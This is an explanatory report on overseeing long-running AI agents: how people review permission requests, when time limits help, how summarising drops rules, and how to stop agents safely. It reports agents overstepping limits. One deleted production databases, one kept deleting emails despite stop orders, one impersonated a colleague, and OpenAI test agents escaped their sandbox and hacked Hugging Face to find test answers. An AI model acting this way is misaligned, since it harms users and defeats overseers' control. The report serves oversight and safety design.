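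This check tests whether the user authorised an action, not whether the work is correct. It would miss an agent entering the wrong tax rate in a project file, because the harness doesn't send such edits for checking. A test of the tax calculation might catch that mistake but wouldn't detect the agent publishing the file without authorisation, so a developer who wants to catch both errors needs both checks.

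### How people answer permission requests

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran most commands or changed files. This worked much like a dead-man control, since the agent had to wait if nobody answered.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger.

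An experiment in the same report provides more direct evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

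Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both checks would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. A human check that caught 13.6% of commands independently of the software would have caught about 16 of those 116. The testers mostly caught the commands that were also easiest for the software to catch.

The experiment probably makes people look worse than they are in their own work. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic was evaluating a product that it sells. But real incidents point the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request told the user too little, for instance by showing a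 command that ran a script without showing what the script would do. (Some reports involved both problems.)

As described earlier, experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically in more of their sessions, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction. Such an interruption is far better evidence of attention than an approval, because the person had to know what the agent was doing. But a supervisor who sees nothing wrong has no reason to interrupt, so a lack of interruptions could mean that the supervisor is either satisfied or absent.

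Permission requests from AI agents closely resemble the alarms that train drivers cancel by reflex. Both come often, look much the same each time, usually turn out not to matter and can be dismissed with one familiar movement. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. But a user who approves a dangerous command by reflex has authorised the harm, whereas the driver has only lost a warning.

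### Asking people less often

Developers responded mostly by having agents ask users fewer questions. One method is to run the agent in a sandbox, where it can act freely but cannot reach anything outside. Anthropic found that this cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Other developers ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step.

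Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. By 12 November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI's Codex also offers an automated reviewer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, criticizes commercial agents for often making people choose between constant permission requests and a reviewer they can barely control.

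Some evidence from real use suggests that the change made Claude Code safer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, differences in the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

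Auto mode replaces the user's approval of commands with a check that judges them better, but it also removes the only step that required somebody to be there. A user can start a job and leave, and the agent will continue unless it has a question or the check blocks too many of its actions. This may be an improvement overall, since a person who approves everything provides little protection, but anyone who wants a person to stay involved now has to ask for that separately.

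### What proof of attention would cost

A useful check on a supervisor would ask a question that they can answer only by looking at the agent's work. For an agent that writes to customers, the harness might show three recent messages and ask which one promised a refund. The question has to change each time, or the supervisor will start answering out of habit. The evidence should come from a record that the agent can't edit, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably also describe its work misleadingly. If the supervisor doesn't answer correctly in time, the agent should lose its riskier permissions or stop.

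This is the "cognitive" alerter that American rail investigators wanted for years. It remains almost as untested for agents as it was for trains. It could also fail the same way as cameras that watch a driver's eyes, because a person can read the messages and still trust the agent too much to notice a mistake.

Anthropic's experiment suggests another method: planting an occasional dangerous request that the harness will never carry out. If supervisors were as inattentive as the paid testers, a single planted request would expose about 86% of them. But planted requests take up time, and people who get used to them may start treating a real danger as another drill.

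The main drawback of either method is the time it takes the supervisor. At OpenAI's October average of about 46 hours of agent work per researcher per day, a two-minute check for every 15 minutes of work would take a researcher about six hours a day. Checking once per hour of work would reduce this to an hour and a half, but each check would cover four times as much work, and a mistake could run four times as long before anyone looked.

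A less demanding arrangement would require human approval only for actions that nobody can undo. These made up about 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's February study, so a run of 1,000 actions would produce about eight requests. Software would still have to pick out the right eight, but the auto mode results are encouraging because the model usually recognised the danger and went wrong over whether the user had agreed to it. Sending every irreversible action to a person, even when the user seems to have agreed already, would avoid many of those mistakes but add a few unnecessary questions.

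## When limiting running time reduces failures, in software and in AI agents

A cap on running time doesn't need an attentive supervisor or a reliable test of the agent's work, and it limits the harm that can build up before somebody checks. It makes failures less likely only if the failure rate rises during a run. Limits on pilots' hours make sense because pilots are more likely to make a mistake the longer they work. If an agent's failure rate stays constant, restarting it more often won't prevent failures, and if the rate falls during a run, restarting it more often will cause more of them.

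### The arithmetic of splitting a run

If a system has a constant failure rate, λ, its chance of running for a time T without failing is exp(−λT). At a rate of 0.1 an hour, for instance, it has a 37% chance of getting through ten hours. Splitting the time into n equal fresh runs doesn't change this, because each run has a chance of exp(−λT/n) of finishing without a failure, and multiplying the n chances together gives exp(−λT) again.

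To describe a rate that changes, engineers often use the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to time t is

exp(−(t/η)^k)

Here η sets the time scale and k, the shape, sets the direction. The failure rate rises during a run if k is above 1, stays constant if k is 1, and falls if k is below 1. The chance that n fresh runs of length T/n all succeed is

exp(−n^(1−k) × (T/η)^k)

When k is above 1, a larger n shrinks the exponent and the chance of success goes up. When k is below 1, the chance goes down. For a job of length T = η:

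| Failure rate during a run | 1 run | 2 runs | 4 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises (k = 2) | 37% | 61% | 78% | 88% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 37% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Falls (k = 0.5) | 37% | 24% | 14% | 6% |

Failure rates often fall the longer a program runs. A badly configured program tends to crash in its first few minutes, so one that has run for an hour is probably past the period when it is most likely to fail, and restarting it returns it to that period.

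The formula assumes that each restart makes the system as good as new. This assumption fails if a watchdog reset leaves faulty data in permanent memory, or if a restarted agent begins by reading its predecessor's mistaken notes. The formula also ignores the time restarts take.

Checking the work at each break has a separate benefit, even if the failure rate is constant. Suppose an agent has an even chance of finishing an eight-hour job without a mistake, and a perfect check at the end makes it start again if it made one. On average it needs two attempts, or 16 hours. With the same check every two hours, it repeats only the quarter that went wrong and averages about 9.5 hours.

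The advantage shrinks when the check misses mistakes. The best AI code reviewer in the previous section caught 55% of wrong changes. If a check matches that rate and never rejects correct work, and the agent gets one retry after each rejection, the job has a 70% chance of being correct with checks every two hours, compared with 64% with a single check at the end.

### Software that gets worse the longer it runs

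Some software clearly becomes more likely to fail the longer it runs. On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer counted tenths of a second since startup and converted the count to seconds by multiplying it by a binary version of 0.1 that was slightly too small. The error was about 0.03 seconds after 8 hours and 0.34 seconds after 100 hours, roughly how long the battery had been running. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in 0.34 seconds, so the radar searched the wrong place.

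Restarting the computer would have reset the error to zero. A few days before the attack, the US Army had warned Patriot users that very long running times could cause this problem, but it did not say how long was too long. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

Aviation regulators have limited running time because of similar faults. In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power on Boeing 787s at least every 120 days. After 248 days of continuous power, a counter in each generator's control unit would overflow, and the unit would shut the generator down. If the control units had all started together, the aircraft would lose all its generators at once. In 2017 EASA ordered airlines to restart certain Airbus A350s before they reached 149 hours of continuous power, because some systems could otherwise lose contact with the aircraft's data network.

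These cases are ideal for a time limit because engineers knew the cause of the failure, could calculate when it would occur, and could clear it completely by switching off the power.

Most ageing in software is less predictable. Programs may fail to release memory they no longer need, leave files open or accumulate small rounding errors. In 1995 Yennun Huang and colleagues at AT&T proposed restarting such programs on a schedule, which they called software rejuvenation. In their model, a program starts out healthy, later enters a state in which it is likely to fail, and can fail only from that state. Even if the chance of each transition is constant, the overall failure rate rises with running time, because a freshly started program has to deteriorate before it can crash.

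Suppose a program takes a week on average to deteriorate and another week on average to crash. It has a 74% chance of getting through a week without crashing, and a 94% chance if it restarts every day. The daily restarts are worthwhile if a planned interruption at a quiet hour does much less harm than a crash at a busy one.

### What longer tasks reveal about agents

Researchers studying whether agents behave like this have mostly reanalysed METR's tests, which measure a task's length by how long it takes a human rather than how long the agent runs.

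Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent that succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks would then succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This model fitted METR's 170 tasks about as well as the curve METR used. It implies that agents should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those they complete half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio closer to a quarter but within the margin of error.

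In January 2026, Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter, k, below 1 for every model, which means a failure rate that falls as a task goes on. k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. This changed Ord's mind. The following month, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall during a task. If so, time limits would do harm unless they came with checks. With k at 0.6, splitting a task that an agent completes half the time into four fresh runs would lower its chance of success to 30%.

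Hamilton was more cautious, noting that METR's longer tasks are also harder and that the standard curve fitted about as well as the Weibull. The more serious problem is that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one, a possibility Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure for each hour of human work, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent will complete 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Treated as a single survival curve, these figures give a failure rate that falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, even though the rate is constant within each task.

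Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however much data they contain. Running the same task more than once can help test for this. In the example, two separate runs at a one-hour task both succeed 53% of the time, which is also the success rate of a single run at a two-hour task. A constant failure rate always produces this match, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. If the rate rose within each task, with k at 2, both runs would succeed as often as a single run at a task only 1.4 times as long. If it fell, with k at 0.5, the matching task would be four times as long.

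Zhao applied this test to repeated runs that METR had published. In the older of two data sets, the five most capable models, including o3 and GPT-5, all appeared to have rising rates. In the newer set, nine of the ten most capable models appeared to have rising rates when Zhao used all the tasks, but none clearly did when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing. No model in either set had a clearly falling rate.

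This weakens the case for falling rates more than it supports rising ones. The test assumes that the runs' results are independent once task difficulty is accounted for. A technical problem affecting several runs at once would make them succeed or fail together, which looks the same as a rising rate. Longer tasks may also be harder for agents than human working time suggests. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

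### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent's failure rate could plausibly rise as it runs because a mistake can influence everything that follows. At each step, the agent's model reads a context containing its instructions and a record of its actions and their results, including any earlier mistakes.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen share of errors. The more errors they included, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at that turn, so the length of the history alone did not explain the decline.

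Larger models were just as susceptible to their past errors. But past errors did not affect models trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the history also helped the models that did not reason. The tests used models from 2025. Most leading agents now reason before acting, so past errors probably affect them less.

More recent work shows that different parts of the same job can fail in different ways. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its reasoning switched off. The model processed 400 records one at a time, numbering each and saying whether it had seen it before. The rate of first mistakes in recognising repeats rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, while the model made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. The second half was partly harder by design,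 because a record could repeat one from 300 steps earlier only in that half.

Serval also changed one of the model's past answers so that its count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct count came before every message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. Correct information from outside the agent can therefore fix some of the errors a restart would fix, without discarding everything else, but the reminder has to come from a source that has the right answer.

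In larger tasks, the first mistake may come long before anyone notices a problem. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude trace what went wrong in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The mistake that led to failure typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against it appeared before the failure, but the agents usually did nothing about it and never managed to remove the error.

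These figures cannot show whether the failure rate rises, because the sample contains no successful runs and the method identifies the earliest mistake. But they suggest that a time limit would often take effect after the mistake and before the failure. Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the mistake was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

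Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of recovery with a model much like the one for ageing software. At each step, an agent has a 3% chance of making a hidden error, and once it has done so, a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. The same model can show what restarts would achieve:

| Over 100 steps | Chance of avoiding irreversible failure |
|---|---|
| One run, errors never corrected | 11% |
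| Four runs of 25 steps, each starting clean | 32% |
| Ten runs of 10 steps, each starting clean | 57% |
| One run, with a 25% chance per step of correcting an error | About 60% |
| Ten runs of 10 steps, each inheriting the last one's errors | 11% |

The probabilities are invented, but the last row would be the same whatever they were. A restart that passes on the error achieves nothing.

### How agents lose their instructions

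A context can hold only a limited number of tokens, the word fragments that models read. When it is nearly full, the harness usually prompts the model to summarise the work so far, then replaces the history with the summary. Developers call this compaction. Because the agent is handing over work to itself, compaction shows what may happen when a time limit forces a handover.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The instructions barred the agents from copying the original program, using the internet, or building their version on top of the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules and the tenth omitted about two. Each new summary drew on the last, so a missing rule did not return.

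When asked to keep any constraints that should persist, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) found a similar loss with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was told to keep safety rules. In that study, 53% of the rules survived one round of summarising and 10% survived five.

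Losing a rule doesn't always lead an agent to break it. In the runs that Salle and colleagues studied, the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so missing rules cannot explain why they started. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence of harm. Chen gave agents rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then asked them to do what the rules forbade. Seven models never broke a rule while the full history was in their context, but they did so in 30% of cases after a single summary.

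Omitting the rule caused the violations. In one test, the model GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when Chen put it back. Omission mattered most for rules about the company's own practices, because models tend to refuse obviously harmful requests, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, regardless of their instructions. These tests used very short summaries, and longer ones preserved more of the rules. Agents stopped breaking the rule when the harness restored the original after every summary.

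Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions from 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. The next summary omitted 6% of instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its files, but the files don't record that the user said not to touch the customer database.

The same study comes close to testing shorter runs directly by varying how full the context could get before the harness summarised it. The harness summarised the GPT models' contexts 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest setting, and about twice or less at the highest. More frequent summaries made no measurable difference to the scores of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. They lowered the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score from about 0.60 to 0.38 on a test of reproducing research papers. The sample was small, with three papers and two runs per setting.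 Still, shorter contexts did not help these agents, as they should have if long contexts steadily made them worse.

### Drift from the assigned goal

An agent can also gradually stop following instructions it still remembers. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in a simulated investment fund. The agents were assigned the goal of maximising profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to reduce emissions. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, drifted towards reducing emissions. The newer models, all from 2025, kept to the assigned goal almost perfectly for 30 steps.

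The researchers then had the newer models continue from GPT-4o-mini's full history after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash began to drift too, although both had resisted the same pressure when they started from scratch. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a longer test where the goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 did so reliably. Most of the others recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the shares they had inherited.

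Drift seems to be a smaller problem in the newest agents. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on four recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to build 108 computer games from written specifications. A typical game took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the model, and the longest build needed 14,407 calls to the model. In the development logs, the agents rarely lost track of the goal.

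They still made plenty of mistakes. The best model scored 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the games worked as specified. Building a game is also a favourable case, because the goal stays the same and nobody is pressing the agent to abandon it. The result is good evidence that an agent can work for several hours without drifting, but weaker evidence about an agent that deals with customers all day.

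Some long runs fail without a gradual decline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that in simulations of a vending-machine business, every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely escaped. The collapses were not clearly connected to the context filling up. A time limit would not prevent the collapse, but it would end a run that was unlikely to recover. A harness that detects repeated actions would usually end the run sooner.

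The experiments do not support a general rule that agents get worse with time. Mistakes in an agent's context, or instructions missing from it, can raise the agent's failure rate, but the number of hours it has been running is a poor guide to what its context contains. The best recent models also seem much less affected than those of 2024 and 2025.

### Why an agent is not a tired pilot

Running an agent for ten hours does not wear out or otherwise change the AI model. Given the same context, the model would be as likely to make a mistake in the tenth hour as in the first minute. Only the context and the things the agent has altered, such as files and accounts, are different.

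Rest also differs from a restart because a pilot wakes up less tired and still remembers yesterday's flight, while an agent that starts with an empty context loses everything it had learned along with its mistakes, including which approaches failed and why it made each decision. Starting a new run is more like replacing the crew with pilots who have never seen the aircraft, so its success depends heavily on the briefing.

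| What the next run receives | What the break removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The original task only | All mistakes and drift in the context | Repeating work, and possibly the same mistakes |
| Original instructions and finished files | The agent's reasoning and conversation | Errors in the files, and lost reasons for decisions |
| The agent's own summary | Detail | Missing rules, and false beliefs presented as facts |
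| The full history | Nothing | The errors and drift continue |

For most long jobs, the best default seems to be passing on the original instructions word for word, along with the files. This avoids the loss of rules that Chen measured and lets the agent recover its progress. Someone still has to check the files, because the next run is as likely to rely on a wrong figure in a spreadsheet as on a right one. Notes on failed approaches are also worth keeping if they include the evidence, so that the next run can test them.

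Even an empty context doesn't guarantee a fresh start, because changes the agent made to outside systems remain. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner through a company's chat system. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. A restart would have ended the waiting, but the new run would have found an account with the wrong name and no explanation.

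Notes can also carry an aim from one run to the next. A short run gives an agent less time to carry out a harmful plan, unless it can write the remaining steps into a file that the next run will read and follow. An agent with no bad intentions might also misunderstand its task, record the misunderstanding as the goal, and pass it on to every later run.

### What counts as one run

A limit on running time has to specify what it applies to. Suppose each copy of an agent must stop after four hours, and the harness then starts another copy with the previous one's notes. After six copies, the work has gone on for 24 hours without a check, although no copy has broken the limit. AWS's eight-hour cap on each machine has the same gap.

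How to measure an agent's running time depends on the purpose of the limit. If the purpose is to clear errors from the context, the count can reset whenever a run starts without anything the previous run wrote. Compaction shouldn't reset it, because the new context includes a summary written by the previous run. If the purpose is to limit the harm an agent can do before it is checked, only a check by a person or an independent device should reset the count, because a series of runs that each start with an empty context can still issue bad refunds all night.

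Pilots' duty rules close a similar gap with weekly and monthly caps. An equivalent rule for agents would set one time limit for the whole task and count every copy's running time toward it. In the example above, a task with an eight-hour limit would stop after the second copy until somebody had checked the work.

The time allowance should count the combined hours of every agent on the task. If one agent starts five others and all six work in parallel for an hour, there are six hours of work to check, and up to six times as much harm could have built up. The allowance also has to cover work that an agent leaves for later. If an agent schedules a job for 3 a.m. and then shuts down, the job should draw on what remains of the original allowance. Otherwise it will start with a full one.

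## What happens when an AI agent is stopped

When a dead-man switch or watchdog timer trips, it is supposed to leave the system in a safe state. A braked train is safe on most stretches of track, and a reset controller starts again from a known condition. But an AI agent may stop halfway through a database change, with some emails sent, a payment made and programs it started still running on other machines.

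A stopped train is safe only while its brakes hold. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) describes a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil that its driver parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. The driver set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept pressurized. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. Air then leaked from the brakes, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

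Abruptly stopping a chemical plant can cause an explosion or leak, so operators shut it down in a fixed order. Stopping an AI agent can also be unsafe if its job must continue. For example, if an agent adjusts the heating in a greenhouse, stopping it is safe only if a thermostat or a person takes over.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Clearing an agent's context does not undo its changes to the outside world, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can only partly reverse them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which snapshots of the whole computer restored local files when rewinding the conversation did not. These snapshots cannot reverse changes the agent made outside that computer.

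| What the agent was doing | What a sudden stop can leave | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a database | Some records changed and others not | A transaction, or changes made in a separate copy |
| Sending messages | Some people told and others not | Holding messages back until the work passes a check |
| Paying a supplier | A payment that the company's books don't show | A unique number for each payment, so that nobody makes it twice |
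| Running programs on other machines | Programs that continue without the agent | A list of those programs, and credentials that expire |

Messages are especially hard to take back. In early 2026, the software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, access to his text messages. It sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and wrote to random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Stopping the agent could prevent further messages but not take back those people had already read.

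In their guidance, Casper and Mindermann therefore make whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects.

### A database change interrupted midway

Suppose a shop stores prices in dollars and asks an agent to convert a million past orders to cents. The agent multiplies each price by 100 and processes 2,000 orders a second, so the job should take 8 minutes and 20 seconds. A time limit stops it after five minutes, when 600,000 prices are in cents and 400,000 are still in dollars. Nothing marks which prices were converted, so a price of 2,000 could mean $2,000 or $20.

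Restarting the job makes this worse. If the new run begins with the first order, it multiplies the already converted prices by 100 again, so a $20 order becomes 200,000 cents, or $2,000. Letting the first run finish would have done less harm than stopping it.

The agent could instead make the whole conversion in one transaction, a group of changes that the database either applies completely or discards. If the agent stops before it commits the changes (makes them permanent), every price remains in dollars and the shop loses only five minutes' work. But a transaction this large can delay other users of the table, and some databases, including MySQL, can't undo changes to a table's structure this way.

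A staged change is often better for a large table. The agent adds an empty column for prices in cents and fills it in small batches, while the website continues to use the unchanged dollar column. If the agent stops after five minutes, the next run fills the 400,000 remaining cells. Repeating a batch does no harm because the calculation always starts from the dollar price. When all the new prices pass a check, somebody switches the website to the new column and deletes the old one a week later. Only that deletion is hard to reverse, so it is the best step to reserve for human approval.

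If the agent started the conversion as a separate program on another machine, that program could continue after the agent stops. If the program's database credential expires after ten minutes, the program loses access even if nobody finds it. The database must also close connections that are already open, because some databases check a password's expiry only when a program logs in. Expiry is a sudden stop, so it is safe only if the database change can survive an interruption.

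Transactions protect against unfinished work but not against mistakes in finished work, because a database commits a mistaken deletion as reliably as a correct one. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that an agent using Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups recovered only part of the data. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes that an agent's work take effect only if the result meets conditions set for the task. In the shop's case, one condition might be that the table still contains a million orders.

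### Work that spans several systems

A database can undo its own unfinished changes, but agents often work across systems that have no shared undo. If an agent books a hotel room, pays a deposit and emails the guest, and the booking turns out to be for the wrong week, no single transaction can undo all three steps. Database researchers proposed a partial solution called a saga in 1987, in which each step has a compensating action. Here the harness would send a correction, request a refund and cancel the room, in that order.

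Compensation may not fully undo an action, since the hotel may keep a fee and the guest may already have booked a flight. The harness also needs its own record of the agent's actions, because the agent can't supply one after a sudden stop. *POLAR* (2026) describes several systems that apply sagas to agents, but criticises them for letting people inspect the reversal only after it has run.

Another approach is to delay outward actions until they have been checked. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes in a separate copy and queues emails, payments and similar actions. It checks the combined result before applying the changes and releasing the queue. If the agent stops before the release, nobody outside has received anything. In tests, the system reduced irreversible failures with modest delays and few extra approvals. However, it doesn't suit tasks such as negotiating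 with a supplier, where the agent needs each reply to choose its next step.

A stop during the release can still lead to repeated actions. If 300 of 500 emails have gone out, a new run may send all 500 again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, lists this as a known failure after a restart. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any form of rollback, so developers can't assume that an agent system has it.

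Undoing one agent's work can also damage another's. If a second agent has already written a report using the converted prices, reversing the conversion makes the report wrong. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) suggests recording which tasks used which changes, so that the system reverses only the faulty task and those that relied on it.

Machinery standards distinguish cutting the power immediately from bringing a machine to rest first and then cutting it. Similarly, when an agent reaches a routine time limit, a harness could reasonably let it finish its current transaction before shutting it down. But if the agent is causing harm, each extra minute adds to A, the delay before the stop takes effect, so the harness should stop it immediately. The harness should also do the cleanup itself, for the same reason that Ganssle distrusts a recovery routine running on a crashed computer.

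### Why one interval doesn't suit every task

An agent's tools and permissions determine r, the rate of harm in the exposure formula, so the right interval varies from task to task. Suppose a supervisor checks an agent every ten minutes, a stop takes one more minute to work, and the company will accept a loss of up to $50 before the stop takes effect:

| Task | Highest rate of harm | Exposure with ten-minute checks | Longest interval that keeps exposure to $50 |
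|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting documents in a separate copy | $0.10 a minute in wasted computing | $1.10 | About 8 hours |
| Issuing vouchers | $20 a minute | $220 | 1.5 minutes |
| Buying advertisements | $500 a minute | $5,500 | None |
| Any task, with permission to delete the customer database | Everything in one action | The whole database | None |

For the documents, ten-minute checks are more frequent than necessary. They would interrupt the supervisor 48 times in eight hours. If each took two minutes of the supervisor's time at $60 an hour, they would cost $96 in total to guard against losses of about a dollar each.

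The same interval is much too long for the advertisements, and shortening it would not be enough, because the agent can spend $500 in the minute needed to stop it. The company therefore has to lower the spending rate, r. If it capped spending at $10 a minute, a check every four minutes would limit exposure to $50.

The situation in the last row occurred in April 2026, when an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that provides software to rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the company's cloud provider, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

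An agent's r can also jump partway through a task. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was doing routine work when it had trouble with a credential, searched local files for another, and found one that gave it far broader access. A calculation of exposure therefore has to include every credential the agent can reach, not just the permissions it needs for its task.

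Even when harm takes many actions, an agent can act too fast for a person to intervene. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code deleted about 466 files a second. At that rate, it could delete some 280,000 files in ten minutes. Somebody would have to notice and stop it within about two seconds to keep the loss below 1,000 files.

A delay before deletion becomes permanent can make longer intervals between checks workable again. PocketOS's cloud provider reported that it had recovered the data and added such a delay, according to Particle.news. If a provider keeps deleted databases for 48 hours, a daily check leaves time to restore one, although customers would have no service until then.

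### The inbox incident

Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose emails OpenClaw deleted, had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summarising step described in the previous section, and the agent lost her instruction.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and a screenshot of her messages to the agent. She asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, and ordered it to stop twice more by 6:03, but it kept issuing commands to delete emails. She could not stop it from her phone. The agent stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", the computer it was running on, according to messages she sent it that are quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without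 permission*.

The damage was probably smaller than Goldman's report of an entire deleted inbox suggests. The agent's reply to Yue described archiving or trashing hundreds of emails. Archiving doesn't delete an email, and Gmail, which she was using, normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

Yue was paying attention and knew something was wrong, so a better check on the supervisor would not have helped. A typed order works only if the harness promptly passes it to the model and the model obeys it. Ending the agent's processes requires neither, but Yue could not do that from her phone. A button that withdrew the agent's access to the mailbox could have reduced the delay from minutes to seconds.

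### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked another company's systems during an internal test, and OpenAI took much longer to find out. It was measuring how well the models could break into computer systems, with some safeguards off, in an environment meant to keep them away from the internet. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

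| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by agents in the test. They advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes an internal service that the agents have compromised offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
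| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents' activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and stops the tests. |

Hugging Face ended the intrusion after monitoring software that uses AI to sort security signals detected it, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff closed the flaws the agents had used, removed their access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so the change suggests that its earlier response was slower than it wanted.

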